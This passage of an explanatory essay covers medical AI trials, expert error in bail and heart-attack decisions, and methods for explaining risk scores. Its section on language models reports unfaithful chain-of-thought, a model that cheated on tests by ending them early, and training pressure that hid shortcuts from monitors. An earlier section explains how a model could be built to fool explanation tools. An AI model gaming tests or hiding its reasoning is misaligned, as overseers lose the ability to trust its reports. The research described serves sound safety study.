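In Kenya the tool received only what a clinician had typed. In a study with 98 primary care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Google tested whether AMIE can collect the information itself. The patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat before their appointments, and their doctors could read the chat or a summary of it.

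Physicians watched every chat live. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that they never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 chats is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors still wrote better treatment plans than AMIE did. AMIE's advantage on difficult drug questions evidently didn't make it better than doctors at planning care for these patients.

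Writing for Google, Schaekermann (2026) presents the results more optimistically in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved relationships or anything else.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital, starting with triage in the emergency waiting room. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This should show whether MAI-DxO can gather the information it needs from a patient instead of a case file, but the comparison won't show whether patients end up healthier.

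## Where the experts go wrong

Judges and doctors could have done better with the facts on file, but that alone doesn't show what they did wrong. A judge might treat the same record differently on Monday and on Friday, which is noise. Or a judge might be consistent but always give the current charge too much weight, or overlook a useful fact further down the file. A judge could remove the noise by being more consistent, but finding the right weights takes data on what released defendants went on to do.

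To tell these errors apart, researchers build a second kind of model, which predicts the expert's decision instead of the outcome. In bail cases, it estimates how likely the judge is to jail a given defendant. Researchers train it only on past decisions, without data on who missed court.

### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

Suppose a judge predicts the risk of several hundred defendants, and a researcher finds the weighted sum of recorded facts that best reproduces those predictions. The formula applies the judge's usual weights consistently, without the errors that come from fatigue or distraction. It can predict outcomes better than the judge does, even though its weights came from the judge's own predictions. This method is called "judgmental bootstrapping", a name Kleinberg and colleagues trace to the psychologist Robyn Dawes in 1971.

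Psychologists use a framework called the lens model to work out when bootstrapping succeeds. It treats the recorded facts as a lens through which the judge looks at an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The researcher fits one formula to the judge's predictions and another, using the same facts, to the real outcomes. The judge's accuracy is then

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation:

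| Term | What it correlates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | The judge's predictions and the outcomes | To be found |
| Re | The outcome formula's predictions and the outcomes | 0.6 |
| Rs | The judge formula's predictions and the judge's own | 0.7 |
| G | The two formulas' predictions | 0.9 |
| C | What the two formulas leave unexplained in the judge's predictions and in the outcomes | 0 |

Noise in the judge's decisions lowers Rs. Giving facts the wrong weight, or overlooking them, lowers G. C is positive if the judge has useful private information, or notices an informative combination of facts that a weighted sum can't capture.

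In the example, C is zero, so the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.378. The judge formula applies the judge's weights perfectly consistently, so Rs is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The outcome formula has an accuracy of 0.6. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 0.162 of the judge's 0.222 shortfall, and using the wrong weights accounts for the other 0.06.

A judge with enough useful private information can beat the formula. With these numbers, the second half of the equation is C × 0.8 × 0.714, so the judge wins only if C is above about 0.28. A judge with a C of 0.2 knows something useful that isn't in the file, but reaches only about 0.49 and loses, because departing from the formula does more harm than good overall. The formula also copies the judge's weights, so it predicts badly if those weights are very bad.

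### The same test on New York judges

Kleinberg and colleagues had no records of the judges' predictions, so they couldn't calculate these correlations for New York. Instead, they trained a model to predict whether judges would jail a defendant. They then repeated their comparison of lenient and strict judges, but chose the extra people to jail using the model's estimate of how likely judges were to jail them rather than their predicted risk.

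| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Rise in jailing rate | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges, for the same fall | 4.7 points | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges, for the same rise | 6.6 points | 13.4% |

A model that copied the judges' usual choices achieved roughly half the gain that came from ranking people by predicted risk. It had no data on missed court dates, so it did better than the judges only because it left out whatever made them depart from their usual pattern.

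Kleinberg and colleagues built separate models for judges with at least 5,000 cases to test whether averaging could explain why a model of many judges outperformed them. An average of many opinions can beat most individuals, even if each of them is consistent. The separate models also outperformed the actual decisions. In the national data, too, a model of the judges' choices did better than the judges.

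Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information. They suggest mood and striking details, such as a defendant's appearance or eye contact, as possible sources. None of these was in their data, so the test shows that unrecorded influences did harm on average, but not which ones.

Noise explains only part of judges' errors. Nearly all low-risk defendants had a low predicted chance of jail. Among high-risk defendants, that chance varied widely, and for some it was as low as for people who posed almost no risk. Kleinberg and colleagues had expected judges to struggle most with the middle of the risk range, as school principals do when they rate teachers. The model used only recorded facts, so a judge's mood can't explain the variation. Judges must have been giving some of those facts weights that didn't match the risk.

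### Too much weight on the current charge

Sunstein (2019), in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, attributes much of the algorithm's advantage in bail cases to judges giving too much weight to the current offense. He calls this "Current Offense Bias" and compares it to availability bias, the tendency to think something likely because examples come easily to mind. A judge with this bias tends to jail low-risk people accused of serious crimes and release high-risk people accused of minor ones.

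More recent New York figures show how differently judges and a risk tool treat the charge. The city's release assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to come back to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares its recommendations with judges' decisions from 2021 to 2023:

| Charge | Tool recommends release without conditions | Judges grant it |
|---|---|---|
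| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% |

The tool's recommendations differ by 13 percentage points between violent felonies and misdemeanors, while the judges' decisions differ by 53. This doesn't prove that judges misjudged the risk, because some may have been trying to prevent violence, regardless of the aims New York law sets for them, and the 2019 reform restricted bail for many of the lesser charges.

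The charge may be a poor guide to whether someone will attend court. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Risk levels are more predictive than charge severity* reports that people charged with the most violent crimes were about as likely to miss court (11%) as people charged with low-level felonies such as theft. Selective labels weaken this comparison. If judges release people accused of violence only when everything else about them is reassuring, those released will be unusually safe, and the charge will seem to matter less than it does.

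Rambachan's test doesn't have this weakness, and 8 of the 25 busiest judges failed it even when it allowed for them being harsher on felonies for reasons unrelated to risk. Deliberate strictness on serious charges therefore can't explain all of the errors, though the test doesn't show that the charge caused them.

### Doctors' simple picture of a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated how much of the patient's record doctors use when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. They built a long series of risk models, each the best they could find for a given number of variables. They then checked how well each model predicted test results in new patients, and how well it predicted which patients doctors had chosen to test.

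A model with 224 variables best predicted test results, while one with 49 best predicted whom doctors chose to test. The extra information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive but had no detectable relation to whom doctors tested. Doctors seem to ignore many small clues that are informative when combined. They used the 49 variables in the simpler model roughly as they should, since the variables more closely related to test results were generally also more closely related to the decision to test.

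The two numbers are only a guide to complexity. When several variables carry similar information, the method's choice among them is partly arbitrary, so the 49 variables aren't a list of what doctors think about. The comparison also leaves out anything complicated that doctors notice at the bedside.

Among high-risk patients whom doctors didn't test, 74.2% came from the fifth of patients whose risk the simpler model understated most. This suggests that overlooked clues matter in practice, although part of the pattern would appear anyway, because the simpler model can't understate a patient's risk by much unless that risk is high.

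Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors' model was too simple. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl had suggested the opposite, that people use too complex a model and that a statistical formula does better by being simpler. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think the difference may arise because modern methods can fit complicated patterns that older formulas could not.

Doctors also give some facts too much weight. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others with the same predicted risk, at a hospital that tested only 2.9% of patients. To check for a wider pattern, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built separate risk scores from symptoms, demographic facts, and other parts of the record. If doctors weighed everything correctly, these partial scores would not help predict who got tested once the full risk score was known. But patients in the top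 quarter for symptoms were 5.3 percentage points more likely to get a test than their full risk justified, and those in the top quarter for demographic facts were 0.8 points more likely. Doctors gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs, which are long series of numbers and much less striking than a patient in visible pain.

Most of the effect of symptoms came from those that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, meaning those more common among people with a blockage than among people without one. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a blockage, and a certain symptom occurs in 40% of patients with a blockage and 10% of other patients. Fewer than 4% of patients with the symptom then have a blockage. A doctor who treats the symptom as a strong sign because it is four times as common among patients with a blockage will overestimate the danger.

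Nine of the 16 symptoms Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined were stereotypical, including chest pain and shortness of breath but not dizziness or nausea. The 7% of patients with the highest risk based on stereotypical symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk justified. Doctors treated them as if they had moved from the middle of the risk range to the top 2%. Once the researchers accounted for stereotypical symptoms, symptoms in general had little further effect on testing.

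Doctors may get better at choosing whom to test as they gain experience. With each year since finishing their training, they tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients 0.04 points less often. Over ten years, that would add up to nearly 6 points for the highest-risk patients. This is only a correlation, and the doctors who stay in emergency medicine for decades may have been better from the start.

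Bail judges have less opportunity to learn this way because they get little feedback and few of their cases are alike. Rambachan and Ludwig calculate that even if every recorded fact were reduced to a yes or no, the New York defendants would have 134,062 different combinations of facts, with about four cases for each.

### What the mug shots showed

Judges also see the defendant's face, which the New York data left out. In 2024 Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict judges' decisions from mug shots. The pixels alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in jailing that their models could predict. The quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail based on their faces were jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people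 arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. (That small difference is also a reason not to assume that judges everywhere overreact to the charge, although a violent charge isn't always the more serious one.)

The model predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether its predictions merely reflected age, sex, race or skin color, or how dominant, trustworthy, attractive or competent a face looks. These traits explained 22.3% of the variation in the predictions, but accounting for them barely reduced the model's ability to predict jailing. People who guessed from the mug shots whom judges would jail did only modestly better than chance, and their guesses didn't explain the model's success either.

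To find out what the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program gradually alter a single mug shot in whatever way most increased the predicted chance of jail, and then in whatever way most reduced it. This produced pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in the features that affected the prediction. Comparing real photos of people with high and low predicted chances of jail wouldn't have helped much, because any two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

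The researchers showed these pairs to people recruited online and paid them for correctly guessing which face had the higher predicted chance of jail. At first, participants were right slightly more than half the time. They learned the correct answer after each guess, and their accuracy soon rose to nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference in their own words, many said that one face looked better groomed. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and these ratings correlated with the model's predictions.

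Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure with new pairs of faces that didn't differ in grooming. This time participants noticed that some faces were wider or puffier, a trait the researchers call "heavy-faced". Using outsiders mattered because researchers looking at altered faces might see whatever they already believed.

How well-groomed and how heavy-faced defendants looked both predicted judges' decisions, even after accounting for demographics and the facial traits known from earlier psychology. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, a difference equal to about 24% of the overall jailing rate. They jailed the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced quarter, or about 30% of the overall rate. The people the researchers consulted at a public defender's office and a legal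 aid society were not familiar with either pattern.

Defendants might look untidy because of drug use, mental illness or poverty, but the features didn't seem to be just stand-ins for these. In an experiment, people playing the role of judge saw a criminal record with a mug shot that the researchers had randomly altered. They were more likely to choose jail when the altered face was less well-groomed or less heavy. This shows that such features can influence a decision, but the participants weren't judges and their decisions were hypothetical. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively interpret the effect of faces on real decisions as judicial error.

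If they are right, some of what looked like noise in New York may have been a consistent habit. A judge who always jails untidy people looks erratic to a researcher who has only the court file. If tidiness has nothing to do with court attendance, this habit has the same effect on accuracy as random variation. But it would be easier to warn a judge about a habit.

### Disagreement among magistrates in Harris County

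*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also tests the noise explanation. It covers 22,361 bail hearings, mostly for the more serious misdemeanors, before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. For each magistrate, the researchers built many short decision trees that fit the decisions about equally well. They set aside the roughly 18% of decisions that none of the magistrate's trees predicted, then looked for simple rules in the rest.

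With the hardest cases excluded, a decision tree at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The exclusion inflates this result. If a typical magistrate's excluded decisions counted as failures, 85% would fall to about 70%.

To measure consistency, the researchers compared a case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. Decisions by the same magistrate matched 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for different magistrates. The 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, in 82.5% of all cases. Two cases picked at random would therefore match about 71% of the time. The 76% also leaves out decisions that fit no rule. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative, because the researchers calculated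 both figures from the same sets of cases.

Some of that gap may be because certain magistrates are stricter with everyone, but they also seem to respond to different facts. The trees for two magistrates predicted opposite decisions in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger, compared with about 56% of cases overall. Age was important for predicting the decisions of all 21 magistrates. For 12 of them, the 15 most important facts also included whether the defendant was Black. A defendant's chances could therefore depend heavily on the magistrate, even if every magistrate were perfectly consistent.

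The researchers read the forms for 100 of the excluded decisions, where random variation should be easiest to find, and form errors or missing facts explained every one. Form errors make a magistrate look more erratic than he is, because the decision was recorded wrongly.

This evidence is incomplete because the researchers don't report a similar reading of decisions that the trees did predict. Almost any hearing includes some detail that isn't in the data, so a reader might have found equally good reasons for the opposite decision. The study also has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't be used to estimate C. A magistrate may have a genuine reason for departing from the usual pattern and still give it too much weight, which would be consistent with the New York finding that such departures made decisions worse on average.

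## Why the algorithm's own reasons are hard to read

A lawyer can ask a magistrate to explain a bail decision and then dispute the explanation, but a risk score is only a number. Sometimes outsiders can't explain the score because the owner keeps the formula secret. In other cases the formula is public but too long for anyone to give a short reason for one person's score.

### Secret formulas and long ones

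*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* applies the term "black box" to both kinds of formula, but they need different remedies. The owner of COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret, so defendants can learn their answers and their scores but not how the answers produced the scores. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, and a secret formula may turn out to be simple. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. It is a logistic regression on 43 facts, so a patient reader could check its results with a calculator. But Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, point out that prisoners and the staff who assess them typically can't see the scoring rule behind such tools.

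Publishing a boosted-tree model would help much less. Suppose a bail model has 500 trees, and each tree uses the answers to three successive yes-or-no questions to pick one of eight numbers. The model then contains 4,000 numbers, and 500 of them apply to any one defendant. For a 20-year-old man with a past warrant, one tree might add 0.4 percentage points to his predicted risk because he is under 23 and has a pending charge. Another might subtract 0.2 points because he is under 25, faces a theft charge and has never missed court. Perhaps 180 of the trees would use his age, and its effect in each would depend on the answers to the other questions.

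A clerk with enough time could add up the 500 numbers and reproduce the defendant's score exactly, so nothing about the model is hidden. But nobody could contest 500 small adjustments at a bail hearing. Reducing them to "because he is young" would mislead, since his youth raised the score in some trees and lowered it in others.

Neural networks that process images are even harder to interpret, because their inputs are pixels rather than named variables. That is why the researchers in the mug shot study had to alter faces and pay people to make guesses about them before they could come up with a description like "well-groomed".

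### Dividing a score among the facts

The usual response is to use a second method to summarize, after the fact, what the model did. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the facts about a person as the team and the change in the score as the winnings.

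Suppose the baseline risk is 20%, which is the model's score for an older defendant with no past warrant. Youth alone makes it 25%, a past warrant alone makes it 30%, and both together make it 55%. The two facts have raised the young man's score by 35 percentage points, and SHAP has to divide these between them. It adds the facts one at a time, notes how much each one changes the score, and averages over every possible order:

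| Order | Credit to youth | Credit to the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Youth first | 5 (20% to 25%) | 30 (25% to 55%) |
| Warrant first | 25 (30% to 55%) | 10 (20% to 30%) |
| Average | 15 | 20 |

The credits always add up to the difference from the baseline, here 15 + 20 = 35. The same method applies with more facts, but the number of orders grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten facts. One version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the averages exactly. Another, KernelSHAP, works with any model but estimates the averages from a random sample of combinations.

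This division hides how much of the rise depends on the combination of youth and a warrant. Alone, youth adds 5 points and a warrant adds 10. The other 20 of the 35 points appear only when a defendant has both. SHAP splits those 20 points evenly between the two, so the result looks just like that of a simpler model in which youth always adds 15 points and a warrant always adds 20. But the two models would score other people differently. A young man with no warrant would have a score of 35% in the simpler model and 25% in this one.

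Some versions of SHAP report a separate credit for each pair of facts. But RisCanvi uses 43 facts, which make 903 pairs, and a model may also respond to combinations of three or more.

The credits also depend on whom the defendant is compared with. If the baseline is another young defendant with no warrant, whose score is 25%, then youth gets no credit and the warrant gets 30 points, even though the model and the defendant are the same as before. Software often averages over many reference people, so the choice of those people affects the explanation.

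Even a perfect set of credits would explain only the model's score, not what makes people miss court. The warrant adds 20 points to the man's score, but it might not itself make him more likely to miss court. It might only be a sign of unstable housing, which the file doesn't record. In that case, clearing the warrant would lower his score but wouldn't make him more likely to attend. Help with housing might, even though his score would stay the same.

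### Why explanation methods disagree

LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. The weights serve as the explanation. Other methods, which work only for certain models, calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. Data scientists often run several of these methods on the same prediction and get different explanations.

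For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then trained a neural network on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data and used six explanation methods to rank the facts by their importance to each prediction. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were defendants for whom the facts one method ranked higher were generally those the other ranked lower. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either gave a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favorite method, or said they didn't know.

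*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so two of them can disagree without either having failed. For example, asking how much the score would change if the defendant were a year older is different from asking how much his age contributed compared with an average defendant. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output with the same baseline before concluding anything from a conflict. That is sensible advice for a data scientist, but a court would still have to decide which question a defendant is entitled to have answered. Krishna and colleagues did find, however, that LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed about which regions of a photograph mattered to an image model.

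Minor technical choices can change an explanation too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands and explained the same 120 cases again. Only 0.8% to 5.8% of the predicted categories changed, but a large majority of cases received a materially different SHAP explanation. KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so their explanations vary a little even when nothing has changed. The shift in the credit given to age was larger than this ordinary variation in all six conditions tested for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME.

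### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Researchers could usually have chosen a different model from the one they used that predicts about as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. If the best points table is wrong 30% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every table that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

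Many different models can fit the same decisions about equally well, even when the models are very simple. In the Harris County bail study, 40 short decision trees fit one magistrate's decisions about equally well, and 1,188 fit another's. Good models of the same decisions can use completely different facts, so the researchers averaged each fact's importance over many trees instead of relying on one.

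Using 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons, Singh and Castillo found 78 points tables with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The points for a given fact about a prisoner varied widely from table to table. Even so, two tables chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and nearly 70% got the same prediction from all 78.

That is a lot of agreement for models of this accuracy. Similar tables were right about 65% of the time, and two of them would have agreed on only about 55% of people if their mistakes had been unrelated. The tables mostly made the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo also required the tables to meet conditions on fairness and on the direction of each fact's effect, which may have made them more alike. Earlier research on COMPAS data, without those conditions, often found much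 more disagreement.

For people near the cutoff, the choice of table can decide the outcome. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". A person who learns that an equally accurate model would have given the opposite answer can reasonably ask why the institution used this one.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the tables produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the individual. In their test data, this method labeled 27.8% of non-reoffenders high risk, compared with 43.0% for ordinary tables trained on the same data. But it also labeled 31.1% of reoffenders low risk, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary tables. Each score would still come from a single table that a person could read, but two prisoners might get their scores, and so their reasons, from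 different tables.

Medical image models can disagree even when they have the same design and training data. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each model, changing only the last layer's random starting values. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. The copies of one model disagreed about only 1.2% of blood cell images, but those of another disagreed about 50% of breast ultrasounds. These figures count a case even if only one copy in 50 differs, so any two copies would disagree much less often. More accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several copies and sending the cases on which they disagree to a doctor, though this would miss cases that every copy gets wrong.

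Two models that give the same prediction can have different explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression, two at a time, on 24 datasets, using only cases where all the models predicted the same category. SHAP's rankings of the facts had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons, and in 55.6% of those between a tree-based model and the regression. Among COMPAS defendants whom both kinds of model labeled high risk, the main factor was prior convictions for boosted trees, with 38% of the credit, and age for logistic regression, with 42%. The difference matters to defendants because they can challenge errors in their conviction records but can't change their age.

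Thackshanaramana's explanation is that trees can respond to combinations of facts, whereas an ordinary logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each. In a simple weighted sum, SHAP's credit for a fact is

credit = weight × (this person's value − the average value)

so the credit for youth is the same whether or not the defendant has a warrant. In a tree model it can depend heavily on the warrant.

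The result is probably less dramatic than it looks. Two models can both label a man high risk when one puts his risk at 51% and the other at 80%, and we would expect their explanations to differ. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the regression, so some of the difference may come from the explanation method. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of model was much smaller. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that when two models give different credit to the same inputs, this is not conclusive evidence that they work differently inside.

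### Explanations that look sound but aren't

A developer can hide how a model works by exploiting the way LIME and KernelSHAP test it. Both methods run the model on altered cases, many of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 convictions. A developer could build a model that uses race to score realistic cases but switches to a harmless rule whenever a case looks artificial. The explanation would then mostly describe the harmless rule. Krishna and colleagues cite several papers showing that people can manipulate explanation methods in this way or use them to make a biased model look fair.

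An explanation can also mislead unintentionally. Thackshanaramana examined 200 people in a census dataset for whom boosted trees and logistic regression made the same prediction about income. Sex was consistently among the three most important facts for the regression but not for the trees, where marital status and relationship ranked highest. If the relationship field contains entries such as "husband" and "wife", it also reveals a person's sex. An auditor who saw only the trees' explanation might then wrongly conclude that sex played little part, even though the explanation credited each fact correctly.

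### When a language model writes out its reasons

Language models seem to avoid these problems because they can write their reasons in ordinary sentences. Many now produce a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor can read, for example, that pneumonia was ruled out because the patient had no fever. The passage explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

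Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported on such a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's models at the time, acknowledged using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A medical equivalent would be a model that adopts a diagnosis because a referral note suggests it, then writes a page about the patient's symptoms without mentioning the note.

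*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how a prompt can affect a model's answer either through the model's written reasoning or directly. When the effect is direct, the reasoning may be sensible and even support the right answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it. One way to check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Whether the reasoning is faithful seems to depend partly on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. For example, a model may need to write out the steps of a long drug-dose calculation to keep track of them. The same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This seems more likely when the model recognizes a disease at once, and the doctor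 might then read a persuasive argument that had no effect on the diagnosis. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that also found frequent unfaithful reasoning in settings more natural than tests with artificial hints.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful for detecting misconduct. Naru News describes a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that cheated on programming tasks by ending the tests early so that it appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

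That advantage may disappear if developers train a model to write more acceptable reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for that model, and the full safety report includes evidence of this effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, which analyzes a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

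In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run, although that run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. A hospital that rewarded a model for explanations its doctors liked might have the same problem.

Misleading reasoning can also appear without this kind of direct pressure. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models that learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior, the models still cheated but wrote as though they were solving the problem.

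Newer models may put less of their reasoning in writing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If so, even an accurate and complete transcript would show only part of the model's reasoning.

### Looking inside the network

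Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a network instead of relying on what it writes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* does this to measure how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. In one test, the researchers block the direct connections from the prompt to the answer, so that the model can use only the reasoning to produce the answer. In another, they block the reasoning and leave the prompt. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model didn't need it. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each part of the text. These methods can show that a diagnosis didn't depend on the written reasoning, but not which symptom or stray remark led to it.

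Other methods look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested problems with her vision. It hadn't named a disease, but the researchers found internal activity corresponding to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a different symptom, which is good evidence that the concept helped produce the original answer.

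This is closer to a reason for a single decision than SHAP credits or a chain of thought, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the answer changed with it. But they had to interpret the patterns and choose which ones to test, and they may have missed other influences on the answer. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

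Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. Krishna and colleagues applied two methods that use a network's internal calculations to the same image model, and the correlation between the methods' pixel rankings was only 0.001.

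## Whether a simple, readable model would do as well

Most of these difficulties would disappear if a person could check the model by hand, but a court or hospital might have to give up some accuracy to use a model that simple. The loss seems to be small for bail, because the useful facts are few and already have names, but it could be large for X-rays and heart tracings.

### The argument for readable models

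The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that a more accurate model must be harder to read. She is mainly discussing data already organized into meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions. With such data, she argues, boosted trees and neural networks usually do little better than a logistic regression or a short list of rules. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more from reading its models, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

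Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations partly on logical grounds. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, a court could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them.

Rudin also argues that judges often have to combine a score with facts from outside the file, which is difficult if they don't know what the score already includes. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She also points out that long questionnaires lead to more typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 2% of forms with two.

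Her main example is a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- anyone with more than three earlier offenses

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules in the Broward County data by minimizing

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS is fairly easy to match, since untrained people recruited online also came close to its accuracy, and Rudin notes that experts designed it without any standard machine learning method. But the result shows that a court could replace COMPAS, whose formula is secret, with three lines of text and lose almost no accuracy.

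Companies have little reason to offer such a model, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

Rudin disputes the usual argument that complex models find patterns too subtle for a short rule. She argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might be able to use it too, although building one takes more skill and computing time. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so one of them could plausibly be short. How often a short model does as well has to be tested on each kind of data.

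### How to build a points table

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, describe a method that needs only ordinary statistical software. They call it "select, regress and round":

1. Select a few inputs, adding one at a time and always choosing the one that most improves the model's fit.
2. Fit a logistic regression that uses only those inputs, which gives each one a weight.
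3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is a small whole number, such as 3, and round the others to the nearest whole number.

Jung and colleagues tried this on bail, using 165,000 nonviolent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office handled between 2010 and 2015. With a limit of five inputs, the method selected age, past failures to appear, the type of charge, unstable housing and the type of defense attorney. Points for unstable housing would count against poorer defendants, and people could object to some of the other inputs too. Such objections are much easier to discuss with five inputs than with 500 decision trees. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only age and past failures to appear.

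The weights below are invented, but they produce the points in the actual table. The largest weight is 1.20, so multiplying every weight by 2.5 raises the largest to 3.

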